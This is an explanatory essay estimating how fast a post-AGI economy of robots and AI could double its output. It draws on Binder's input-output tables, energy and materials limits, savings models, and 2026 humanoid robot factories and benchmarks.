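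A reader asked why evolution should have found the fastest possible design, since nobody treats a cheetah's speed as the limit for a vehicle. The author agreed that "upper bound" was wrong. Engineers might do better than evolution, or worse, because fruit flies can reproduce without building industrial facilities such as steelworks. Another commenter proposed growing insects in bulk and merging them into large biological robots. The author replied that larger and more complex organisms reproduce more slowly, and that nobody knows how the robots would take instructions.

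### Energy, heat and mines

Machines also need power, and a growing economy has to use energy to build its power supply. A solar panel that takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 a day will produce as much energy as it took to make in ten days, which is its energy payback time. If all the panels' output goes into making more panels, their number can grow at a continuous rate of at most 1 divided by the payback time, so the shortest doubling time is about 0.7 times the payback time.

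One commenter cited studies that put the payback time of solar panels at one to four years, and concluded that a solar-powered factory would need years to copy itself once storage is included. With continuous reinvestment, those payback times allow a doubling every eight months to three years, which is somewhat faster than the comment suggests but much slower than a doubling every few weeks. Another commenter replied that no law of physics sets the payback time at a year. Duckweed, a floating plant that also lives on sunlight, can double in a day or two.

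In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4*, Binder estimated how short the energy payback time of solar power could get. Most of the material in today's panels is there to make them last about 25 years. He designed a system to last one year, with thin panels, storage for the night and power lines 1,000 kilometres long. It would generate the energy used to build it in about ten days, assuming materials take as much energy to produce as they do now. He then added the delays and the factories to the calculation.

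| What the calculation includes | Highest growth rate per year (continuous) | Shortest doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Energy to make the panels, storage and power lines | 35 | 7 days |
| Also the days that materials spend in processing | 29 | 9 days |
| Also the factories, and the time to build them | 16 | 16 days |

Across Binder's four designs, the shortest doubling time stays between about ten days and a month, even if transport and waiting add twelve days at every link in the supply chain. The designs depend on perovskite tandem cells, a type of solar cell that no one yet makes at large scale. Current reserves of iodine and caesium would run out at about 100 terawatts, five to six times the world's present power use, though seawater contains more iodine and other designs might avoid caesium. Binder cautions against taking the exact numbers too seriously, and he thinks robots and chips,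 with their long supply chains, may hold growth back more than energy does. His result means the energy supply doesn't rule out doublings within weeks, though something else still might.

Lemoine (2025), in *Energy and Growth*, derives a related condition from an economic model. Long-run growth requires the energy obtained to stay far enough above the energy invested in obtaining it. Only a manufactured source such as solar panels can meet that condition, and one way to do so is to have robots make the panels and use robots and energy to make the robots.

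Heat limits how large the robot population can grow. Sunlight warms the Earth whether or not panels catch it, but fusion and fission add heat, and Davidson and Hadshar note that producing significantly more energy than the planet receives from the sun would make it uninhabitable. They assume that robots could use 5% of incoming sunlight, enough for 100 trillion humanoids that each run on 100 watts, as a human body does. Fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots exist, so the population could double 30 times. If the doubling time halved after every three doublings, it would fall from a year to a few hours.

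That calculation starts from a product that companies have barely begun to make. A robot economy would also have to double its factories, mines and power stations, which already exist in huge numbers. The world now uses about 18 terawatts, and 5% of sunlight is about 550 times as much, or nine doublings. In the worked example, the tenth doubling takes six weeks. So if energy use grows in step with machines, it would reach 5% of sunlight before doubling times fall to days, unless costs fall faster than in that example. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that other kinds of capital may have less favourable experience curves than robots.

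A critic in the comments argued that mines would hold growth back much sooner. Finding a deposit and proving it worth mining usually takes more than a decade, planning and permits take about two more years, and construction takes another two to three. The author replied that some of this is bureaucracy and that robots could work day and night. He added that a three-year building time doesn't mean that doubling must take three years, since investors could start eight times as many mines in each three-year cycle as in the one before. This is correct, but investors would have to pay for those mines three years before the factories needed the ore, which raises the cost of growing fast.

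The author argued more broadly that shortages of raw materials have never capped economic growth, because people found substitutes or new deposits. Another commenter objected that limited land kept populations close to subsistence for most of history. The economy has grown by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000 since farming began. The commenter therefore thought it would be surprising if such a shortage occurred within the next tenfold increase, but much less surprising within the next thousandfold increase.

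### One country growing faster than the rest

In the January podcast, Davidson and MacAskill, who co-wrote *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, also discussed why authoritarian governments might have a structural advantage over rival states during such growth. Reinvestment is one possible reason. In the earlier table, a country whose machines are twice as productive as today's doubles its stock of machines in about a year if it reinvests all its output, and in about five years if it reinvests 20%. A government that can hold down consumption could therefore lose the race to AGI and still overtake the winner in industry.

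They also asked whether a leading country could come to produce more than the rest of the world combined. If a country with a tenth of world output doubled its output every year while other countries' output stayed constant, it would pass their combined output in just over three years. With a five-year doubling time it would need about sixteen years, giving other countries much more time to copy the technology or ally against the leader.

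## A growth estimate from US industry tables: Binder's one-year doubling

Davidson and Hadshar's manufacturing ratio leaves out mines, power stations and railways. To include them, an estimate has to trace each product back through its suppliers. Binder used input-output tables, published government data on what each industry buys from every other, to estimate how fast an economy run by machines could grow.

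Binder assumes that AGI exists and can run robots well enough to replace production workers, and that production methods otherwise stay as they were in 2017. He leaves out self-improving AI and experience curves, so the growth rate stays constant instead of rising.

### Leontief's tables and von Neumann's growth rate

The economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output analysis in the 1930s. In 1945 he used his tables to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. Military planners who feared a war with the Soviet Union then used the method to study how quickly industry could rearm.

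The tables show how much of each input an industry uses per dollar of output. The entry for steel in car manufacturing, for example, gives the value of the steel that goes into each dollar's worth of cars. The US Census Bureau surveys businesses every five years, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis turns the answers into tables, the latest of which cover 2017. Companion tables list the equipment and buildings that each industry holds.

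The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the fastest rate at which such an economy can grow if it puts everything it makes back into production. On that path, output satisfies

x = Ax + gBx

- x is the list of what each industry produces in a year.
- A gives what each industry uses up to make one unit of its product, including replacements for worn-out equipment. (Binder keeps the replacements in a separate table, which gives the same answer.)
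- B gives the equipment and buildings that each industry needs per unit of yearly output.
- g is the yearly growth rate, the same for every industry.

Ax is the output that production uses up, and gBx is the output that goes into new equipment and buildings, which leaves nothing for households. Most mixes of output don't satisfy the equation for any g, because the economy would run short of some goods and have too much of others. One mix does, and it gives the fastest growth that an economy with the same recipes can sustain. For that mix, 1/g is the largest eigenvalue of (I − A)^(−1)B, where I is the identity matrix.

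### An economy with two industries

Suppose an economy makes only machines and materials, with these illustrative recipes.

| Per unit of yearly output | Machine-making | Materials |
|---|---|---|
| Materials used up | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Machines worn out | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Machines in use | 0.8 | 1.2 |

The mix that balances is 90 machines for every 40 units of materials.

| In one year | Machine-making | Materials | Total |
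|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 90 | 40 | |
| Materials used up | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Machines worn out | 4.5 | 2 | 6.5 |
| Machines in use | 72 | 48 | 120 |

Production uses up all 40 units of materials. Of the 90 new machines, 6.5 replace worn-out ones, which leaves 83.5 to add to the 120 already in use. So the growth rate g is 83.5 ÷ 120, or about 0.70 a year. If new machines start work immediately, output doubles in ln 2 ÷ 0.70 years, or about one year.

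This is the earlier formula s × m − d, with m calculated from the supply chain. The economy reinvests everything, so s is 1. Its 120 machines build 90 a year, so m is 0.75, and d is 6.5 ÷ 120, or about 0.05.

Leaving out the materials industry would make growth look much faster. Machine-making alone would seem to grow at 0.95 ÷ 0.8, or 1.19 a year, and so double in seven months.

### What the US tables give

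Binder's figure of roughly annual doubling comes from the 2017 tables, which cover 402 industries. The doubling time is still well under two years after accounting for the time needed to build factories. An economy that reinvested half of its output would double every 20 months. Since halving reinvestment halves the growth rate, full reinvestment would shorten this to about ten months, close to his result for plants that run round the clock.

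The posts behind the article, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, show how the estimate changes as Binder adds costs one at a time. The doubling times below follow from his growth rates.

| What the calculation includes | Plants run as they do now | Plants run round the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Also the cost of robots and chips | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Also twice as much capital for mining, oil and gas | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
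| Also construction and delivery delays | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| Also consumption, under a standard model of saving | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

The delays in the fourth row average one month for equipment and six months for buildings. Builders commit materials gradually, so the average delay is about half the construction time. A six-month delay therefore corresponds to a factory that takes a year to build. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, much faster than usual. With delays of six months for equipment and two years for buildings, output would still double in about a year and a half if plants ran round the clock.

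The result isn't peculiar to the US. Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 rich countries, using coarser tables with 45 industries. Finland and France had doubling times of about one year, and Germany had one of the longest, at 1.8 years. The average was 1.3 years, the same as the US figure from those tables. He left Ireland and the UK out of the average because of problems with their data.

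### The slow start

Today's economy makes the wrong mix of goods for growth this fast. On the fastest path, construction would account for about 20% of output instead of 5%, and machinery for 17% instead of 1%. The two-industry economy has the same problem if 84 of its 120 machines start out in materials. It then makes 45 machines and 70 units of materials, but production needs only 25 of those units. Six machines wear out, leaving a gain of 39, so growth in the first year is 33% instead of 70%.

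In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder models the change in the mix of output across 71 industries, keeping consumption at today's level so that living standards don't fall. Output of machinery and metals doubles within months, because the amounts made today are small compared with what fast growth needs. Electricity grows the slowest of the important industries, because it is already large and power stations need a lot of capital. Binder uses electricity output as the best single measure of the size of the economy.

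If plants run as they do now and new capital can be used immediately, electricity output doubles in 4.3 years and doubles again in another 1.9. Running plants round the clock shortens the first doubling to 2.4 years, but realistic construction delays lengthen it to about four. If half of output is invested and the average delay is six months, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second 2.3. With 30% invested and a one-year delay, the first takes 6.7 years.

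Tearing down shops and offices for their parts would save a few months at most, since people still use most existing buildings and few would suit a factory. Binder expects the prices of physical goods to rise at first, as investors outbid everyone else for machinery and builders. Factories might even hire more people during the boom.

A simpler calculation shows why the start takes years but doesn't depend much on how much people invest. Imagine a separate sector of automated factories that reinvests all of its output, while the rest of the economy adds a fixed fraction f of its own output each year. If the sector needs k units of capital per unit of yearly output, total output doubles after

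ln(1 + g × k ÷ f) ÷ g years

Because f appears inside a logarithm, a large change in investment has only a modest effect on the doubling time. Binder finds that the economy doubles in about five years if f is 13%, roughly the share of US output now invested in physical capital, and in about twelve years if f is 0.1%.

His model reaches 20 million robots in about four years and hundreds of millions by the eighth year. He compares the early years with an Epoch AI study of parts suppliers, which found that producing 5 to 15 million humanoid robots a year by 2030 was plausible if demand jumped. The model starts from a mature automated economy, so any time companies need to learn how to build and run automated factories would add to this timeline.

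### A robot that repays its cost in six weeks

The estimate treats labour as nearly free. Binder's example is a robot that costs $30,000 and replaces, hour for hour, a worker who costs $30 an hour. The robot pays for itself after 1,000 hours, or about six weeks of continuous work, as Binder says.

The calculation assumes a price that full-size humanoids haven't reached. They currently cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to the series. A child-sized model from the Chinese company Unitree sells for about $13,500, and Tesla reportedly aims for $20,000 for its full-size robot. At $100,000 the payback time would be 20 weeks, and at $300,000 about 14 months. A robot that worked at half a person's speed would take twice as long to pay for itself. Wages would also fall as robots multiplied, which is also a problem for Davidson and Hadshar's payback estimate.

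The growth rate doesn't rely on wages staying high, because Binder converts each industry's wage bill into a number of workers, then adds the robots and chips that would replace them. One robot running around the clock replaces about four workers. He uses an estimate that 1 petaflop per second (a million billion calculations) is enough to match a human brain. A server that costs $425,000, including its share of the data centre, would then do the work of about 130 people. He says it would pay for itself in about a week, but at his figure of $70,000 a year per worker, it would take 17 days.

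His article says that a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would not affect growth significantly, but the table in *The AI Industrial Explosion* shows that it would lengthen the doubling time from 1.2 to 2.1 years if plants run as they do now, and from 0.9 to 1.5 years if they run round the clock. The brain estimate is also uncertain by four orders of magnitude, so a tenfold increase is not an extreme case. In a reply to readers, Binder, posting as djbinder, accepted that growth could slow a lot if computing cost 1,000 times as much, but he expected the problem to be short-lived because the cost of running AI keeps falling.

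Even cheap robots would have to be able to do the work. Binder argues that an AI that can do every remote job has also learned the spatial reasoning and real-time control that a robot needs. He says the machines themselves have long been good enough. Operators have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s, and surgeons have also operated with them. He concedes that remote control paid off only where a person couldn't be present. That suggests the machines were slower or more expensive than a worker on the spot, even with a person controlling them. But companies also had to pay the operator, a cost that AI would remove.

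If some production tasks still need people, Binder expects them to delay the growth rather than prevent it. His calculation doesn't test this, since it begins with full automation. When Vasco Grilo reposted Fin Moorhouse of Forethought's interview with Binder on a discussion forum, he wrote that the analyses "show an industrial explosion is possible, but say very little about its likelihood" (Grilo 2026, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*). Binder makes a similar point in his series, arguing that economists who forecast slow growth are implicitly forecasting that full automation won't happen. He adds that they may be right, but that this is a claim about technology rather than economics.

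Given his numbers, an economist who accepts full automation but still expects 3% annual growth would have to explain why machines would produce so much less per unit of capital than they did in 2017, or why their owners would reinvest so little.

### Production methods from 2017

Fixed recipes make the estimate too low in some ways. Binder notes that companies designed their 2017 methods around people and human wages. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* considers four changes that need no new technology:

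- removing equipment and services that exist only for human workers;
- bringing average plants up to the standard of the best ones;
- building cheaper capital that doesn't last as long;
- using more labour and less equipment, since labour would be nearly free.

Binder also looks at US tables back to 1947, in case older recipes suit a robot economy better. The 2017 recipes already include the effects of regulation, because the plants in the tables had to comply with it. According to Forethought's summary of the interview, roughly annual doubling holds even under heavy regulation.

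Other features of the tables could make the estimate too high. They describe the average plant in 2017, while an economy that doubles every year would need new sites, ports and power lines all at once, and would use the best locations first. Also, the tables of purchases separate about 400 industries, but the ratios of capital to output cover only about 70 groups. Every industry in a group therefore gets the group's average, even if it needs far more equipment than the others.

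### Metals and energy

The recipes also assume that mining gets no harder. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the stock of buildings and equipment means mining about as much again. The copper content of mined ore has fallen from about 2% in 1900 to 0.5%. Binder estimates in *The AI Industrial Explosion* that it would fall to 0.37% in an economy twice today's size and to 0.15% in one ten times today's size, where copper mining would need 3.3 times as much capital per tonne. Below about 0.1%, copper atoms sit inside ordinary rock minerals, and separating them might take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

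The effect on growth is small for the first few doublings because mining is only about 1% of output. Binder estimates that poorer ores of all metals together would lower the growth rate of 0.79 a year by about 0.02. This estimate is probably too pessimistic because the recipes don't allow substitutes. Aluminium can replace copper in most electrical equipment, though it requires thicker cables and somewhat larger motors.

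Some minor metals pose a different problem. High-temperature magnets need dysprosium, which occurs in a fixed ratio with other rare earths that nobody would want in such quantities. A fast-growing economy might therefore have to mine 50 to 100 times as much material as it needed. It could use ferrite magnets instead, but they store only about a tenth as much magnetic energy.

Oil is the tighter limit, because building enough capital for an economy four times today's size would use up most of the remaining reserves. Coal would last much longer, but burning it on that scale would be disastrous for the climate. Binder therefore modeled replacing the whole energy supply with one technology at a time, assuming that plants run round the clock.

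| Energy supply | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Fossil fuels at today's cost | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| Fossil fuels, with oil and gas five times as costly | 0.58 | 1.2 years |
| Nuclear, at costs projected for 2030 | 0.50 | 1.4 years |
| Solar with four hours of batteries, at costs projected for 2030 | 0.45 | 1.5 years |

Four hours of storage isn't enough to power a grid through the night, so a fully solar economy would grow more slowly than the table suggests. Binder estimates that without fossil fuels, the doubling time at today's costs would be closer to two years than one.

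Together, the limits slow growth further. If output doubled every 1.5 to 2 years without fossil fuels, reinvesting only half of it would lengthen the doubling time to three to four years, or growth of 19% to 26% a year. That is still around ten times as fast as rich countries grow today, but it is below the 30% a year that Erdil and Besiroglu count as explosive.

### Chip factories

Several readers of the series thought that chips would limit growth before energy did, because factories for advanced chips take years to build.

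djbinder replied that chips make up a small share of the capital that fast growth needs, even at pessimistic prices, and that a larger chip industry could make up for long construction times. The arithmetic supports him up to a point. At a growth rate of 0.7, a factory that costs its full price three years before it opens counts for about eight times its price in the growth equation, because the economy would have grown eightfold in the meantime. On the fastest-growing path, data centres account for about 0.5% of output. Even if their whole cost rose eightfold, they would take only about 4%.

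But even an input with a small share of costs can be a bottleneck if nobody can expand its production. In an economy with fixed recipes, robots are useless without chips, however little the chips cost. Whether the makers of chip equipment could double their output every year depends on engineering and skilled suppliers, which the dollar figures in the tables don't measure. The averaging makes a bottleneck harder to see, because chip factories share one capital ratio with makers of much simpler electronics. Binder was sceptical of a chip bottleneck, but he said he hadn't investigated it in detail and might have missed it inside a larger industry.

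### How much people would reinvest

Full reinvestment is the least realistic of the assumptions, and Binder doesn't expect it. Most investment today only replaces worn-out capital, but he argues that people would invest far more once production no longer depended on a fixed workforce.

In *The AI Industrial Explosion* he uses a standard formula for how fast an economy would grow if a planner weighed consumption now against consumption later:

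growth rate = (fastest possible growth rate − impatience) ÷ η

Impatience is the rate at which people discount the future, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Most estimates of η lie between 1 and 2. If the fastest possible growth rate is 0.60 and impatience is 0.02, output doubles in 1.2 years when η is 1 and in 2.4 years when η is 2.

Binder doesn't rely on this formula. A serious risk of catastrophe would make people more impatient, while an arms race would increase saving. He thinks restraint would be hard to sustain, because a country that reinvested more would soon pull ahead.

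### Whether savings would pay for the build-out

Automation also needs funding, and much of today's saving comes from wages, which automation may reduce. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, define "breakaway" as the point where saving from the income of machines and AI systems covers the full cost of maintaining automation and extending it to new tasks. Before that point, automation that cuts wages too quickly can undermine its own funding.

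Their model separates ordinary capital, human labour and artificial labour, meaning AI and robots that do human work but that investors can own and multiply. If owners of machines and of artificial labour save the same fraction s of their income, the condition is

s × (a + (1 − a) × q) ≥ cost of continued automation, as a share of output

where a is ordinary capital's share of income, and q is artificial labour's share of everything paid for labour, human or artificial. Suppose a is one third, owners save 30% of their income, and continued automation costs 15% of output a year.

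| Artificial labour's share of labour income (q) | Owners' saving, share of output | Workers' saving still needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 3% of output |
| 25% | 15% | none |
| 50% | 20% | none |

In this example, breakaway happens while people still earn three-quarters of all labour income. An economy can therefore stop depending on workers' savings long before it can do without their labour. Machines could also do nearly all the work while new investment still depends on workers' savings.

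Reaching breakaway doesn't guarantee staying there. In the simplest version of Edhan and Hellman's model, each further step of automation costs more as fewer human tasks remain. At an unchanged pace, the yearly cost of extending automation is five times as high when machines do 90% of tasks as when they do 50%. Each step therefore has to generate enough extra saving to cover the higher cost of the next. Edhan and Hellman show that a step can do this even if it lowers total output, because it also moves income from workers to the owners whose saving pays for automation.

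The effect on wages depends on how easily artificial labour replaces people. With capital's share at one third, adding artificial labour raises workers' total income if the elasticity of substitution between artificial and human labour is below 3, and lowers it if the elasticity is above 3. The model assumes an elasticity above 1, so it leaves out the case in which human work remains a hard limit on output.

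The paper is theoretical and doesn't estimate these quantities for a real economy, but it does identify an assumption in Binder's simple calculation of the slow start. His automated sector reinvests everything it earns from the first day, so it needs outside money only to get started. If its owners spent most of their income instead, the sector might never become self-financing. In the example above, a saving rate of 15% would delay breakaway until artificial labour earned all labour income, and at 10% breakaway would never come.

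## Robots in robot factories: what the plants of 2026 do

The estimates so far assume machines that can already make more machines. In September 2026 the Chinese robot maker UBTECH opened a humanoid robot factory in Liuzhou and described it as "robots building robots". Some of UBTECH's own robots work there. How closely the factory resembles those in the growth models depends on how much of the work the robots do.

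### The Liuzhou factory

UBTECH says the plant can make more than 10,000 humanoids a year and complete one every ten minutes, according to Global Times' *Robots building robots*. Both figures are design targets, according to Sözcü's *İnsansı robotlar kendi fabrikalarını kurdu*, and the plant has not yet kept up that pace for a year. It makes the legged Walker S and the wheeled Cruzr.

Demand may be a tighter limit than capacity. UBTECH said at the end of 2025 that it could already make more than 6,000 full-size humanoids a year, the Polish site Fronda reports. It sold 921 in the first half of 2026, according to Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026). That was about 20 times as many as a year earlier, but at the first-half pace, one year's planned output from Liuzhou would take more than five years to sell. Most of the 16,123 humanoids the company sold in those six months were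 smaller models.

Inside the plant, UBTECH's wheeled robots unstack pallets and load and carry materials alongside human staff. In final assembly, people work with rotating tables, power-assisted lifting equipment and collaborative arms, which are built to operate next to people. Each humanoid has more than 2,000 screws, and the arms help workers drive them, according to Kiến Thức's *UBTECH mở nhà máy, cứ 10 phút ra một robot hình người*. Mixnews, a Latvian news site, notes that UBTECH has not disclosed what share of the work its robots do on their own. From what the company has disclosed, the humanoids mostly move parts, while people and more conventional machines assemble them.

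Final assembly may not need people for long. The carmaker XPeng opened a humanoid robot line in Guangzhou four days before UBTECH's, and its first robot went through automated final assembly and walked off the line, according to Newsgd's *XPeng's humanoid robot production line begins operations in Guangzhou*.

### Why ten minutes is not the time it takes to build a robot

Ten minutes is the interval between one finished robot and the next. Many robots are in the plant at once, each at a different stage, and the number follows from a simple rule:

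robots in the plant = time each one spends there ÷ interval between finished robots

UBTECH tests every robot for more than four hours, so to complete one every ten minutes it must have at least 24 under test at any moment, not counting those in assembly.

Leju Robotics' pilot line in Shenzhen assembles a robot in two hours and makes 500 to 1,000 a year, according to China Daily's *Shenzhen launches first humanoid robot production line* (2026). A line that built one robot at a time for 2,000 working hours a year would make 1,000, so the interval between finished robots on the Shenzhen line is probably close to the build time. Twelve such lines side by side would finish a robot every ten minutes, though each would still take two hours to build.

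At one robot every ten minutes, the line needs about 1,670 hours to make 10,000 robots, which is one eight-hour shift a day for 208 days. If it ran day and night all year, it would make about 53,000. Binder's estimates include a similar gain from running plants round the clock, but Liuzhou would need night staff, five times as many parts and many more buyers.

Neither number is a doubling time. Suppose, for illustration, that 200 robots worked at Liuzhou and the plant made 10,000 a year. Each would seem to build 50 robots a year, far above anything in the growth models. But that figure credits the robots with work done by the staff and by everyone who mined and smelted the metal and machined the parts.

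### From ore to finished robot

Most of the work on a humanoid happens before its parts reach Liuzhou. Pang Jianxin, a vice president of UBTECH, told Global Times that mass-producing complex components at a competitive cost would be extremely difficult without China's suppliers.

| Stage | What it supplies | Who does the work now |
|---|---|---|
| Mining and power | Ore, fuel, electricity | People operating heavy machinery |
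| Metals and plastics | Aluminium alloys, steel, synthetic materials | People running largely mechanised plants |
| Chips | Processors, sensors, control units | Highly automated plants that need engineers and technicians |
| Components | Motors, gearboxes, bearings, batteries | People and conventional industrial robots |
| Training | Recorded movements for the AI to learn from | People guiding robots by remote control |
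| Final assembly | The complete robot | People, robot arms and, for carrying, humanoids |
| Testing and repair | Working robots | Automated equipment and technicians |

Training alone takes a lot of labour. Reuters visited a centre in Liuzhou where people wearing sensors guide more than 100 humanoids through tasks such as packing boxes. A beginner may need up to 300 attempts to record one successful movement, and an experienced trainer about 50, according to HuffPost Greece's account of the visit. But each recorded movement can help train any number of robots.

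Automating one stage of robot production does little for growth while the other stages need as much labour per robot as before. Suppose final assembly takes a tenth of the labour needed to build a robot, and machines do half of that work. This saves 5% of the labour, so the same workforce can make about 5% more robots.

Japan has had a more automated example for years. *The Rise of the Automaton*, an investment newsletter by Galland, reports that FANUC's nearly fully automated factory in Oshino uses robots to make 11,000 industrial robots a month. That would be 132,000 a year, equal to more than a fifth of all the industrial robots installed worldwide in 2025, yet the world's robot stock still grows slowly.

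### Figure's robots at BMW

The Liuzhou figures are mostly plans. Figure 02, a humanoid made by the American company Figure AI, has a longer record in ordinary production, at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Mixnews, citing results that BMW gave in June 2026, writes that during ten months of 2025 the robot picked up metal parts and positioned them for welding, contributing to more than 30,000 X3s. That is about 140 cars per working day.

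So a humanoid can repeat one task on a real production line for most of a year. The total does not show how its speed compared with a worker's, or how often someone had to step in. The task also suited a robot, since a body shop can present the same parts in the same place every time.

UBTECH has been more open about speed. It said in January 2026 that its Walker S2 robot was at most half as efficient as a human worker, according to *UBTech*, a comment by MERICS, a German research institute that studies China.

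How much a robot produces compared with a worker makes a large difference to how soon it pays for itself. UBTECH's revenue from full-size humanoids in the first half of 2026 comes to about 640,000 yuan ($89,000) per robot, if none of it came from services. Davidson and Hadshar's payback time of five months assumed twice a worker's output. At half a worker's output, with their other figures unchanged, a robot does work worth $60,000 a year and takes about 18 months to earn back its price, before any spending on power, repairs or supervision. It would take longer in China, where wages are lower. AgiBot, a Shanghai company, sells its adult-sized A3 for more than $70,000 with an 18-month warranty, according to the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber.

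### Robot numbers and prices

Factories worldwide had 5 million industrial robots at the end of 2025, 9% more than a year earlier. This is the newest worldwide count, from *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, which the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body, published in September 2026. China installed 354,000 robots in 2025, 59% of all installations worldwide. Sözcü's *Dünyada fabrikalarda çalışan robot sayısı rekor kırdı* gives more exact totals from the same report, with 5.08 million robots in use and 603,000 installed that year.

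| Measure | Latest figure | Growth in a year | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots in use, world, end of 2025 | 5.08 million | 9% | 8 years |
| Industrial robots installed, world, 2025 | 603,000 | 11% | 6.6 years |
| Industrial robots made in China, January to July 2026 | 635,056 | 28.5% | 2.8 years |
| Humanoids of all sizes sold by UBTECH, first half of 2026 | 16,123 | 268% | 6 months |

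The first row is comparable to the modelled doubling time of about a year. The figures imply that roughly 180,000 robots went out of use in 2025. To double the stock in a year, factories would have had to install about 5.3 million robots, nearly nine times as many as they did, and then twice that number the next year to double it again. The IFR instead expects them to install 655,000 in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. If about 4% of robots continue to wear out each year, the stock would reach 7 million at the end of 2029 and still be growing by about 8% a year. These forecasts assume that robots remain broadly as they are now, so they are poor evidence of what would happen after full automation.

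China's output in seven months exceeds the IFR's count of worldwide installations in 2025, so the two figures must be based on different definitions of an industrial robot. The Chinese growth rate is still useful. If output worldwide kept growing at that rate, 28.5% a year, growth in the stock of robots would rise towards the same rate, and the stock would eventually double every 2.8 years.

Only humanoid production is already growing faster than the models require, and from a very small base. HuffPost Greece reports that MERICS estimated China made about 12,800 humanoids in 2025, or one for every 400 industrial robots in use. Humanoid makers can still buy parts and power from a much larger economy, and some plan similarly fast growth. LY iTECH opened a plant in Beijing in May 2026 with a planned capacity of 10,000 a year. The company aims for 100,000 in 2028 and 500,000 in 2030, which would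 mean doubling every eight or nine months.

Falling prices help to explain the boom. The average price of Unitree's humanoids fell 72%, from 593,400 yuan in 2023 to 166,400 yuan in 2025, according to *Humanoid robots are coming—sooner than you think*, an Economist article reprinted in Hindustan Times. That is a halving about every 13 months. Part of the drop may come from selling more small models, so it could overstate how much cheaper a given robot has become. A machine comparable to one that cost about $1 million in the mid-2000s now costs around $50,000.

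Few of these robots add to production yet. The research firm Counterpoint found that more than 60% of shipments in the first half of 2026 were for entertainment, data collection or research.

### Claims that robots will soon copy themselves

The Economist's outlook for 2027 nevertheless includes two claims of much faster progress. Robocurve, a start-up that tests AI models on robots, estimates that the best language models' ability to do physical tasks through a robot doubles every 54 days, DonanımHaber reports. At that pace, this ability would grow about 100-fold in a year. METR's time horizon for software tasks has been doubling less than half as fast.

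Robocurve is new, and it has a commercial interest in becoming the standard measure of robot ability. Its profile at the start-up investor Y Combinator mentions a first pilot with a leading model on a real robot, so the trend probably rests on a short record. *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs*, published by Understanding Robots, expresses doubt that anyone knows how fast robots are improving. GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, briefly led RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks, because it did well on those that need general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest number. It did badly on tasks that need precise movement, so a few more of those could have put another model first.

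Another test suggests rapid progress, at least in simulation. In November 2026 the AI-testing firm Artificial Analysis had nine language models control a simulated Unitree humanoid through ten household and industrial tasks, with partial credit for unfinished ones. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 71 out of 100, compared with 46 for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released in September. But no model got any laundry into the washing machine, and together they racked only five dishes in 90 dishwasher trials, according to Laurente-Ticong in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*.

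Speed is also a problem. When Anthropic tested language models on robot control in July 2026, it paused the simulator while each model chose its next move, because the models would otherwise have reacted too slowly. Robocurve had GPT-6 Astra stand three bottles upright with real robot arms. With the original control software, it succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts, with a median time of 16.6 minutes and an average AI cost of $164. With better control software, it succeeded in all 10, in 4 minutes and for about $13. A person needs a few seconds, and $13 for 4 minutes is still roughly $190 an hour. However, the cost fell by more than 90% without a better model. Such gains are one way a 54-day doubling could happen, but they may run out once the control software is good.

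The other claim comes from Alex Gajewski, co-founder of Pantograph, a robotics laboratory in California. He argues that once a robot can reliably perform a range of dexterous movements, existing AI will be able to chain them into complex tasks, and that robots will be able to assemble copies of themselves within two years. This depends on a reliability that robots lacked in the laundry and dishwasher trials. His claim also covers only assembly. If he is right, robots could take over the last steps at a plant like Liuzhou, but the mines, smelters and component makers that supply it would still need people.

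Robots also wear out and break down. Reflex, a robot maker in New York, wants the wires in its machines to survive 20 million bends. A robot that bent them ten times a minute, day and night, would reach that number in just under four years. In the formula s × m − d, replacing machines every four years raises d from 5% to 25%. With 35% of output saved and m = 3, growth falls from 100% to 80% a year, and the doubling time lengthens only from 12 months to 14. Wear at this rate would therefore do little to prevent an industrial explosion. Frequent breakdowns that need a technician would do much more, because the number of technicians would limit the number of robots.

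Even so, expected timelines have shortened. One roboticist interviewed by Béchard in *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* used to think that home robots were at least 15 years away and now says at least six. He still expects a long gap between a laboratory video and a product. His example is Waymo's self-driving cars, which were on the roads in 2009, though he could not pay to ride in one until 2024.

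## The case for slower growth: tasks that machines cannot yet do

Economists who expect AI to raise growth slowly base their case on the work machines can't yet do. For example, a humanoid robot that can carry parts but can't load a dishwasher leaves plenty of work for people. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, both at Stanford, make the case in most detail in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). They describe the economy as a long list of tasks that are poor substitutes for one another, so the slowest tasks, which they call weak links, limit the whole economy.

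*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up in 1986 because of a faulty seal. It also cites radiologists, whom the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 hospitals should stop training. There are more radiologists today, and they earn more. Reading scans is only one of their tasks, and a machine that does it makes the others more valuable.

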